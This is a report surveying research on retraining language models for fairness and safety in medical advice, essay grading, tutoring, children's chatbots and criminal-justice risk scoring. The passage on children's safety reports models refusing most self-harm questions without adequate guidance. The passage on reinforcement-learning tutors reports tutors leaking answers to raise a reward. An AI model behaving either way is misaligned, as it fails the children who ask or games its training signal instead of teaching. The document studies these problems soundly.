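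GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of the answers to make them safer. Five clinicians then checked 25,000 of the rewrites in three rounds and corrected the inadequate ones to produce a trusted set. The other 20,000 rewrites went unchecked into a pool of candidates, along with 5,000 of the original high-risk answers. Shi and colleagues wanted a method to pick good examples from this pool without anyone labelling them.

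They call their method Scalable Bilevel Data Selection, or S-BDS. It gives each candidate a weight and looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^{\star}(\omega);\,z_i^{\text{safe}}\big),\qquad \theta^{\star}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\,z_j)$$

$\ell$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the recorded answer. There are $M$ trusted examples $z_i^{\text{safe}}$ and $N$ candidates $z_j$, and $\omega$ stands for the numbers that set the candidates' weights $\sigma_j$. The right-hand part trains a model on the weighted candidates, and the left-hand part chooses the weights so that this model assigns high probability to the clinicians' approved answers. The problem is called "bilevel" because one optimisation is inside another.

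Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every possible set of candidate weights. S-BDS instead updates the model and the weights together. The model learns from both the trusted answers and the candidates, and a candidate's weight falls if its loss is above average and rises if its loss is below average. As the model learns the approved way of answering, it assigns reckless answers a lower probability, and they drop down the ranking.

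The method can also discard good answers that are unusual. The model may assign a low probability to advice about a rare disease, or to advice for a group of patients who seldom appear in the trusted set. Shi and colleagues did not test for this, so a hospital using the method should check which patients' examples it discards.

S-BDS also penalises very uneven weights. In a test on general data, an earlier method, SEAL, gave 42% of the total weight to the top 5% of examples, which left most of the others with weights too close to zero to rank reliably. The penalty reduced that share to 13%.

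For the main comparison, each selection method kept 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates, and a model was then retrained on those 20,000. The safety score is the share of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench. The medical score comes from HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors.

| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, medical score | Qwen3-8B, safe answers | Qwen3-8B, medical score |
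|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.3% | 15.1% | 79.8% | 30.8% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 31.2% |
| Chosen by SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9% | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| Chosen by S-BDS | 69.3% | 19.0% | 85.6% | 31.8% |

S-BDS did best on safety for both models, but Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Dropping 5,000 examples at random should leave the share of dangerous answers about the same, yet it raised Llama's safety score by 5.6 points. That is more than S-BDS's 4.6-point lead over SEAL, which amounts to about 22 answers.

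The mix of data made a much bigger difference. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the trusted and selected examples into one safety set and mixed it with 50,000 unscreened answers from the website. Llama gave safe answers to 38.0% of questions after training only on the unscreened answers, 55.6% with an even mix, and 74.7% with only the safety set. Its medical score hardly changed, at 19.9%, 21.3% and 19.8%. Qwen3's safety score rose from 69.7% to 86.3%, and its medical score varied by only about a point.

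A hospital could therefore probably get most of the benefit by rewriting unsafe answers before training, even without the selection method. Most of the time needed would be clinicians' time, since three rounds of checking 25,000 answers means at least 75,000 readings. The computing for a complete run, including selection and retraining, took only 7 to 8 hours on one graphics card.

Both experiments compared retrained models with one another, so they show which data worked best but not whether any model kept all its original safety. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of 480. Unlike the training data, the test questions did not come from real consultations.

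### Do medical models treat similar patients alike?

Researchers usually test for unequal treatment of patients by changing a detail in a written case, such as the patient's race, and comparing the model's answers. A 2024 study by Travis Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 9% less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients. Medical retraining does not necessarily remove such differences.

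Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, tested two general models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and two medical ones, Meditron and OpenBioLLM. They asked the models whether to give patients pain relief and whether to refer them to a specialist or order a scan. They also asked the models to rate their agreement with statements about a patient in triage, where staff decide who needs care first. For the yes-or-no questions, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in the probability that a model gave a particular answer.

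OpenBioLLM had gaps of more than 15 percentage points on six of the ten questions about scans, compared with two questions each for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. OpenBioLLM's largest gap was 35 points. Meditron's gaps in treatment recommendations were all below 2 points, but it was the most sensitive to race and gender when deciding on pain relief, so an audit of only one task would have given a misleading picture of it.

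The gaps in referrals and scans were not statistically significant across all the questions combined. A large gap on one written case may reflect something particular to that case, and ten cases cannot show how often a hospital's real patients would be affected. The cases are also clean summaries, whereas real notes have missing details and contradictions. These audits are a good way to detect that a model responds to race or gender, but they give poor estimates of how much harm would follow.

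### Can training make the answers more consistent?

Poulain and colleagues then tried to remove the differences with preference training. Their method needs no doctor to say which answer is fairer. It uses a second model, the teacher, and builds each training pair in four steps:

1. The teacher answers a medical question that does not mention the patient's race or gender. This is the reference answer.
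2. A program picks a race, ethnicity or gender at random, and the teacher adds it to the question without changing anything else.
3. The model in training, the student, answers the altered question twice.
4. Another program measures which of the two answers is closer in meaning to the reference answer. It marks that one as better and the other as worse.

Suppose the neutral question is whether a patient with severe back pain should get a stronger painkiller, and the teacher model answers yes. The student model's question adds that the patient is a Black woman. If the student generates one "yes" and one "no", the method marks the "yes" as better, which matches the teacher's answer. The student learns to answer as if the question had not mentioned her race or gender.

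About 1,500 questions went into training. Google's Gemini was the teacher, and the students learned through LoRA. In place of DPO, Poulain and colleagues used a related method called SimPO, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log P(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log P(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $x$ is the altered question, $y_w$ the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, and $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens. SimPO differs from DPO in three ways. It needs no frozen copy of the starting model, which saves memory. It averages over the length of each answer, so a longer answer is not at a disadvantage merely because it contains more tokens. It also has a margin $\gamma$ by which the better answer should win.

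For example, let $\beta$ be 2 and $\gamma$ be 0.5. If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the better answer and −1.2 for the worse one, the loss is about 0.74. If training widens the difference from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.47.

After training, the gaps between groups shrank for all four models on both pain relief and treatment recommendations. Meditron no longer showed significant bias in its pain relief decisions, and the remaining differences in triage ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on 500 questions about medical research did not fall much. The results were best when the prompt also asked the models to reason step by step.

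The training questions and test cases came from different collections, so what the models learned carried over to new material. This is encouraging because reductions in bias often fail to carry over to new tasks. The method also worked almost as well when each student model acted as its own teacher, so much of the benefit seems to come from matching the neutral answer. It also means a hospital could try the method without sending anything to an outside company.

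But the method only makes answers consistent. If the teacher's neutral answer is wrong, the student learns to give everyone the same wrong answer. Poulain and colleagues also point out that the two candidate answers may be equally fair, in which case the pair mostly teaches the student to sound like the teacher.

Sometimes the answers should differ between groups, because sex affects many test results and some illnesses. Poulain and colleagues recommend checking that there is no legitimate reason to treat groups differently in the questions used, and this check takes medical knowledge. A clinic that applied the method to all its questions could train a model to ignore a patient's pregnancy.

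### Can closing one gap widen another?

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, retrained a model on cases that represented genders and ethnic groups equally. The cases came from Clinical Challenge, a series of difficult cases with multiple-choice questions in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals. They made male, female and gender-neutral versions of each case and added different ethnic backgrounds. They excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health.

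The researchers retrained GPT-4o mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. The table shows how mentioning a patient's gender or ethnicity changed the model's accuracy, compared with leaving that detail out.

| Patient described as | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
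| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

After retraining, the accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0, and the model remained slightly more accurate for women. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups grew from 6.0 points to 7.9, which a check of gender alone would have missed. Black patients went from having the most accurate answers of the five groups to the least accurate.

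The test set contained only 96 original cases, each in many versions, so one case accounts for about a point and a few cases could explain much of the change. The result is a good reason to check every group after retraining, but it is weak evidence that retraining on balanced medical data generally harms Black patients.

In some specialties, retraining reversed whether the model's explanations leaned towards feminine or masculine wording, but it did not reverse the overall accuracy gap between women and men. Benkirane and colleagues trained a second version of the model to explain its answers, then scored whether the language was closer to typically female wording (positive scores) or typically male wording (negative scores). In general medicine, the score moved from 0.49 to −0.28. In dermatology, it fell from 0.50 to almost zero. In cardiology, the language was already masculine and became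 more so, moving from −1.24 to −1.94.

It is hard to say what these scores mean for patients, because an explanation can use more masculine language without the diagnosis being wrong, and no health professionals helped to judge which differences mattered clinically. The scores do show that a model's explanations can change in ways that measuring accuracy would miss, so a clinic that gives doctors a model's reasoning should check that reasoning as well as the final answers.

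### What has retraining on real records achieved?

Clinics commonly sort patients' messages, and an ordinary mistake can be dangerous because an urgent message may go unread. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 and Mistral models on real messages to Stanford's outpatient clinics. The models had to decide whether each message was urgent and whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer it.

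The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In judging urgency, Llama's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.79 with supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.91 with DPO. Mistral's fell from 0.88 to 0.87 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.85 with DPO, although those changes could be due to chance. DPO clearly improved both models at deciding who should answer. It required roughly two to four times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning.

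One doctor supplied all the correct answers, and the researchers left out ambiguous messages, the ones a clinic would most want help with. Savage and colleagues suggest that better sorting could make care more equitable, but they compared only overall performance, so it is unknown whether patients who write in a second language, for example, would benefit as much as others.

The best case for local retraining comes from Pakistan. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) used 200 notes, labelled by six clinical experts, from a hospital network whose database covers 8.2 million patients. The researchers retrained four small open medical models, with 107 million to 354 million weights, either on public datasets from the United States or on the Pakistani notes.

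The models had to find medical problems, tests and treatments in the notes, find details of medicines such as doses and side effects, and answer questions about the notes. The table shows BioMegatron's results on these three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two scores are F1, and the third is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one.

| Retrained on → tested on | US → US | US → Pakistan | Pakistan → Pakistan | Pakistan → US |
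|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems, tests and treatments | 86.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 57.8 |
| Details of medicines | 95.1 | 78.0 | 91.5 | 68.4 |
| Answers to questions | 95.3 | 60.4 | 87.7 | 56.7 |

Retraining on American records left the model much less useful in Pakistan, and local retraining recovered most of the loss. The other three models followed the same pattern. Compared with American retraining, local retraining raised their F1 scores on Pakistani notes by 8 to 20 points and their question-answering scores by 34 to 50 points. Each local run took one to three hours on one graphics card.

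Patients in Pakistan were getting a worse tool because the available data described patients elsewhere, and a modest number of local notes largely fixed that. Most studies of bias overlook this kind of equity gain. The models were built to read notes rather than hold open conversations, so a loss of refusals is a much smaller concern than it would be with a chatbot.

After training on Pakistani notes, the models did badly on American ones, so retraining had fitted them to one hospital network's records rather than making them fairer in general. Another hospital in South Asia might write its notes differently and would need to run its own test before relying on the model. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how the six experts labelled notes, not from understanding the notes better.

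Retraining was not always the best option. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without retraining, scored 91.0 on finding problems, tests and treatments in the Pakistani notes, ahead of all four local models. The best local models beat it on details of medicines, by 91.5 to 88.5, and on answering questions, by 89.7 to 74.2. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because GPT-3.5's recall and accuracy are identical in every labelling test while the other models' differ, which suggests that the researchers scored it differently. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so a hospital choosing a model today should compare a retrained model with a current general one.

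Of the sampled notes, 54% were from women and 89% from adults, but the scores in the table cover all patients together. They show that the models improved for this hospital's patients overall. The hospital would need to label more notes to tell whether the models read children's notes as well as adults', because so few were available for testing.

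## What can retraining do for graders and tutors in education?

Retrained open models can agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but several give too few top scores to strong writers who are still learning English. Retraining can also make a model better at guiding pupils towards an answer and at talking to young children. The evidence for tutors comes mostly from simulated pupils, so it is uncertain how much real pupils would learn.

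### How does a model learn to grade?

A school or testing company can train a model on essays that people have already scored so that it produces the same scores. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) studied Google's open model Gemma-3-27B after LoRA training on 480 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Each training example contained the scoring guide, the essay question and the essay, and the target output was only the human score, such as 3.5.

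The model is trained on scores without the reasons for them, so it also learns any bias in those scores, such as marks taken off for unfamiliar phrasing. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated grader added no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced the bias in the human scores.

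The usual measure of agreement with human graders is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human scored $i$ and the model scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

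Kappa ignores the direction of errors, and so does accuracy. Suppose a model grades 100 essays from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 80 | 80 |
| One point too high | 10 | 0 |
| One point too low | 10 | 20 |
| Average error | 0 | −0.2 points |

The model has the same accuracy (80%) and the same numerator in the kappa formula for both groups. But errors in group A cancel out on average, while every error in group B lowers a student's score by one point. A school needs the average error for each group to see this difference.

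### What happened to writers with different first languages?

Gayed tested the retrained Gemma on 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human graders had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band for 77.8% of essays, with a kappa of 0.70, and was off by two bands only twice. It did equally well on all eight essay questions. None of them had appeared in its training data, so a school may not have to retrain a grader for every new question.

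The results by first language were less reassuring.

| First language | All essays in the right band | Medium essays in the right band | High essays in the right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | 75.9% | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Korean | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

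The model was more accurate overall for Japanese writers than for German writers, but it moved 48% of the Japanese writers in the high band down to medium, compared with 14% of the German writers in that band. Most Japanese essays were in the medium band, where the model's tendency to score them lower did little to reduce accuracy. Within the same band, writers from the four European language groups scored on average 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers, on a scale from 0 to 5.

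A shortage of training essays does not explain the difference. Chinese speakers wrote 83 of the 480, more than any other group, and the model still scored them low for their band. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers, but the model scored one group high for its band and the other low.

The model might be reacting to sentence patterns that the scoring guide does not penalise. It might also be partly right, since each band covers a range of scores and the best German essays may be nearer the top of their band. This is plausible because 61% of German essays reached the high band, compared with only 17% of Japanese ones. Gayed could not tell which explanation is correct because the public data contains only the bands. A testing company with the exact scores could find out, and should do so before adjusting anyone's marks.

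### Do other retrained graders show the same pattern?

Researchers have tested retrained essay graders on PERSUADE, a collection of about 26,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In 2024, Kwako and Ormerod retrained XLNet, an older language model, on these essays. It agreed well with human graders but slightly widened the gaps in their scores, which favoured girls over boys and white students over Black students. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, retrained a newer model, ModernBERT, and tested it on 10,402 essays, 914 of them by English learners. Bias between groups was higher than expected, though marking spelling errors and parts of the argument in the text seemed to reduce some of it.

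Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, retrained a small open model, DeBERTa, on 10,875 of the essays. They then trained it again with extra essays that GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote to imitate students from the smaller groups. The table shows the version with the best overall agreement. "Shift" is the model's average score minus the human average, in standard deviations.

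| Group | Test essays | Kappa, before | Kappa, after | Shift, before | Shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 0.81 | 0.83 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| Black | 366 | 0.81 | 0.83 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Hispanic | 537 | 0.81 | 0.81 | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other | 106 | 0.81 | 0.81 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| White | 894 | 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

The first model scored everyone's essays too high, by about a sixth of a point on a six-point scale. It was also less reliable for every group except white students, who had written nearly half the training essays. For comparison, the human graders of PERSUADE agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.745.

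The artificial essays removed most of the grader's generosity, which Badola and colleagues count as reducing bias. But the difference in shifts between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.06, so the grader did not treat the groups more alike. Essays from cases where GPT-4o had guessed the students' race wrongly improved agreement more than essays from cases where it had guessed correctly. This suggests that the benefit came from more varied essays rather than from faithful imitation of any group.

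### Why do strong English learners lose out?

A pupil's English should matter much less in a science test than in an essay. Guo and colleagues retrained BERT on short answers to 21 questions from California's state science test, which graders score 0, 1 or 2. They found no sign of bias against English learners when the data included at least about 1,000 learners' answers per question, but some cause for concern when it included around 200.

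The evidence for the reassuring part of this result is weak. The accuracy figures came from a mixed group of pupils, about 15% of them English learners, so a 10-point drop for learners alone would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. The researchers also compared average scores between the groups, but they had only five questions with about 1,000 learners' answers. With five questions, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.0625, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference could not have been significant however consistent the bias was.

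Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, used answers from the same state test but focused on top scores. They chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, kept some 30,000 per question for testing, and trained BERT on only 1% of the training data to imitate a small school dataset. The model was 89% to 94% accurate, but it widened the gap in top scores between English learners and other pupils on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap.

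They measure this widening from the model's errors:

$$\text{widening}=(\text{FP}_{\text{other}}-\text{FP}_{\text{learner}})+(\text{FN}_{\text{learner}}-\text{FN}_{\text{other}})$$

FP is the share of a group that wrongly gets a top score, and FN is the share that wrongly misses one. Suppose 30% of other pupils and 5% of learners deserve the top score. The model wrongly gives it to 3% of other pupils and 0.5% of learners, and wrongly denies it to 2% of other pupils and 1.5% of learners. The gap between the groups' top-score rates grows from 25 points to 27, although the model has a lower overall error rate for learners. It denies the top score to three in ten of the learners who deserve it, compared with one in fifteen of the other pupils who do.

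The cause is probably that learners with top scores wrote fewer than 1% of the answers, and ordinary training favours the majority. The model mostly learns what a top answer looks like from fluent writers and may treat their phrasing as part of the scientific content. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) reports that two other retrained models also under-score highly proficient second-language writers.

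Copying the few existing examples did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o express the scientific content of a top answer by a fluent writer in the style of a real learner's answer. A second model discarded results that looked artificial. Adding 20 of these answers reduced the widening on four of the five questions, in one case from 1.35 to 0.50 percentage points, and hardly changed accuracy. On the fifth question, the widening increased slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70 points. Adding 20 real answers also increased it on that question.

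This method assumes that style and content can be separated, which is reasonable for science but not for an English essay, where style is part of what the grader scores. None of these comparisons can detect label bias in the human scores. Detecting it would require a second set of graders with clear instructions about what to ignore.

Models can show bias even without retraining. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested GPT-4o with instructions alone and found larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model correctly recognised them as non-native. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found that open and closed models used without retraining had similar, mostly small gaps by race and age.

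There is less evidence on dialect, because these studies group students by race or first language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined dialect in reward models, which score answers during preference training. These models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language and often gave such texts lower scores. A school's AI tutor trained with these models could learn the same prejudice.

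### Why do ordinary safety tests miss what children need?

Safety training is tuned to a "modal adult user" (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*). A medically accurate answer to "How are babies made?" is harmless to an adult but may contain far too much detail for a seven-year-old.

Two tests from 2025 address part of this problem. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) was prompted by a middle-school chatbot that some students misused. It tested whether six models refuse requests unsuitable for children, and the results varied widely between models and with the standing instructions they received. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) covered ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17 and found serious weaknesses in leading models.

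Refusing is often the wrong response to a child, however. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries. On questions about self-harm, 84% of answers were refusals without adequate guidance. An attack success rate would count those refusals as safe, even though they fail the child who asked.

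The researchers also examined answers to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter told the child to talk to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible.

The models' average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 when nothing indicated that a child was asking. Stating the age in the instructions raised every model's average above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. Weaker models still got worse over five questions in a row, mainly because they refused more and became less supportive. Hints that the user was a child improved the answers overall, but the share with factual errors, which a child is less likely than an adult to notice, rose from 3.4% to 7.6%.

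Five questions are also too few to show emotional dependence, which can develop over weeks. Arif and colleagues mention a newer test, CAREBench, that covers emotional dependence, grooming and manipulation.

### Can retraining make a model safer for children?

Arif and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B to make KIDLlama. Several stronger models answered children's questions, then revised their answers after a judge model criticised them. Only the 22,097 answers that received full marks went into the training data. After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, a second stage rewarded the model for answers that a smaller judge model scored highly.

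KIDLlama scored 4.9 out of 5 even when nothing indicated that the user was a child. In conversations, its score fell by 0.03 points with each further question, compared with about 0.12 for the original Llama. In 16 test cases about finding a trusted adult, KIDLlama always named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the original never did.

The same judge shaped the training data and scored the test, so the scores partly reflect how well KIDLlama was trained to match that judge's preferences. The human comparisons are better evidence. Three adults each compared 90 pairs of answers from KIDLlama and the much larger Qwen-3.6-27B, and preferred KIDLlama's in 53 to 56 of them. Reviewers from Pakistan, China, India and Nigeria also preferred KIDLlama overall for children in their own countries, though the Nigerian reviewers often disagreed with one another.

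KIDLlama seems to answer everyone as if they were a child, so it would suit a primary school better than a service that teachers also use. Another language model simulated the children in KIDLlama's conversation tests, and human checkers found only 70% of a sample of the simulated questions clearly childlike.

### Can retraining turn a model that answers into one that teaches?

Chat models learn to be helpful, which for homework usually means giving the answer. One possible remedy is supervised fine-tuning on tutoring conversations, but *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) cites earlier work in which this training made models worse at solving problems themselves. A tutor that guides students to a wrong answer may do more harm than one that gives them the right answer.

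Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which the tutor practises on a simulated student and gets a reward for the result. In simplified form, the reward is

$$R=\text{student success}-\lambda\times\text{penalty for poor teaching}$$

where the penalty covers giving away the answer and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. Suppose a tutor that tells has a success rate of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.8, while one that guides has 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0, telling wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, guiding wins by about 0.63 to 0.30.

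*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and found the same trade-off. Without a penalty, the simulated students solved the most problems because the tutor leaked the answers. A higher penalty reduced leaks and improved the teaching, but the students solved fewer problems. A school has to decide how much immediate success to give up for better teaching, and the right amount may differ between a pupil revising for an exam and one meeting a topic for the first time.

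Testing the student afterwards on a new problem should make leaked answers less useful. *The Assistance Dilemma* does this with 8,671 problems but finds that such a test is not enough on its own. Its tutors learned to ask students more often to justify their answers, but they also stopped phasing out their help, because each conversation covered a single problem and the reward did not depend on whether students could later work independently. Training did not change the base model's weaknesses in emotional support.

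*PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor with rewards for several qualities, including guidance, emotional support and not giving away answers. It first uses supervised fine-tuning on conversations generated by a stronger model, then reinforcement learning with simulated students who differ in what they already know. The tutor compared well with open and closed models.

All three tutors learned from simulated students, which do not get bored, copy an answer to finish early or come to rely on the tutor for company. Their results show that retraining can change how a model teaches. They do not show that pupils learn more from it, or that English learners and disabled pupils benefit equally. Testing this would require classroom trials that assess pupils weeks later, without the tutor, and report results for each group.

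## What can retraining fix in criminal justice, and what can it not?

Retraining can help a language model rely less on openly racist reasoning when it predicts who will be arrested again. It cannot correct records that count arrests instead of crimes, or satisfy every common measure of fairness at once when two groups have different recorded arrest rates. The best-known risk tools in US courts and prisons, COMPAS and PATTERN, are not language models. Evidence on language models comes from laboratory tests, and in most of those the researchers prompted the models without retraining them.

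### What does a model learn from arrest records?

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Police and prisons record arrests and returns to custody, which depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who offends. Suppose 40% of the people released from prison in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B. The records then show a reoffending rate of 20% in group A and 30% in group B. A model that matched the records perfectly would rate group B as one and a half times as risky as group A, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. More training on those records would only make a model reproduce this error more closely.

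PATTERN, the federal Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, has this weakness. Its general scale predicts any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years, apart from most traffic offences, and an arrest counts even if it never leads to a conviction. The tool adds up points for as many as 15 items, such as age, criminal history and completed programs. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal history adds 40. Eligible prisoners who stay in the lower two of the four risk categories can earn 15 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days of participation in programs, while others earn 10.

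The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the tool, PATTERN, on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have a new arrest or return to prison than white men with the same general score, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women with the same score. PATTERN therefore overstated Black people's risk relative to white people's, and it understated Native American men's risk by 12.5 points. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the real overstatement is larger, because the test measured outcomes partly by arrests. On the separate scale for violent crime, PATTERN understated Black men's risk relative to white men's, as Black men had more new arrests than white men with the same score.

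PATTERN is also a rare example of a risk tool rebuilt while in use. After reviewers found scoring and coding errors, the Department of Justice rebuilt it with corrected data but the same method, and adopted the new version in 2022. The National Institute of Justice found that the rebuild neither worsened nor solved the racial bias. Moving the cut-off scores between risk categories, which required no retraining, did reduce the tool's racial impact.

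A better outcome measure might help more. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions. In January 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the data. Reconvictions would leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction. They would still miss every crime for which police arrested nobody, so a group that police watch closely could still look riskier than it is.

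Some of the unfairness comes from outside the data and the model. PATTERN takes up to 12 points off a man's general score for completing programs, but prisoners often cannot get a place. In 10 of the 16 case files GAO reviewed, the prisoner had waited more than two years for at least one program. Officials said they intended some programs for people close to release. Still, a high score can partly reflect a waiting list, which no change to the model would shorten.

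### Why do measures of fairness conflict?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as "high risk" and found that, among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of white ones. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts the reply from COMPAS's makers that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

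Both sides were right about the figures. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool whose flags are equally reliable for two groups must make unequal errors if the groups' arrest rates differ. The relationship is

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

where $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom it flagged wrongly.

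Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other 30%, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.7 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 583 | 350 |
| Flagged wrongly | 233 | 140 |
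| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Retraining cannot remove this conflict, because the formula follows from counting people. The formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction, whether made by a points system, a language model or a judge. A more accurate model can make the conflict smaller. If 80% of flags were right and the TPR stayed at 0.7, the false positive rates would be 17.5% and 7.5%.

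A deployer could instead set both groups' false positive rates at 30% and keep their true positive rates at 70%. A "high risk" flag would then be correct for 70% of the people flagged in group A and 50% of those flagged in group B, so a judge who read the flag the same way for everyone would be too harsh on group B.

Making both kinds of prediction equally reliable across groups also makes the difference in how often they are flagged larger than the difference in their arrest rates. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of flagged people and 30% of unflagged people have a new arrest. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other have a new arrest, the tool must flag 67% of the first group but only 33% of the second, so a 10-point difference in arrests becomes a 33-point difference in flags. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) found this pattern in the COMPAS data. The share of Black defendants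 with a high-risk label was larger than the share who reoffended, while for white defendants it was smaller.

Sources disagree on which measure of fairness should come first. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and the National Institute of Justice prioritizes whether the same score means the same risk for each group. But Chouldechova points out that even a tool without predictive bias can do disproportionate harm when a high score brings a stricter penalty. False positives therefore matter more when a score is used to decide who stays in jail than when it is used to decide who is offered help.

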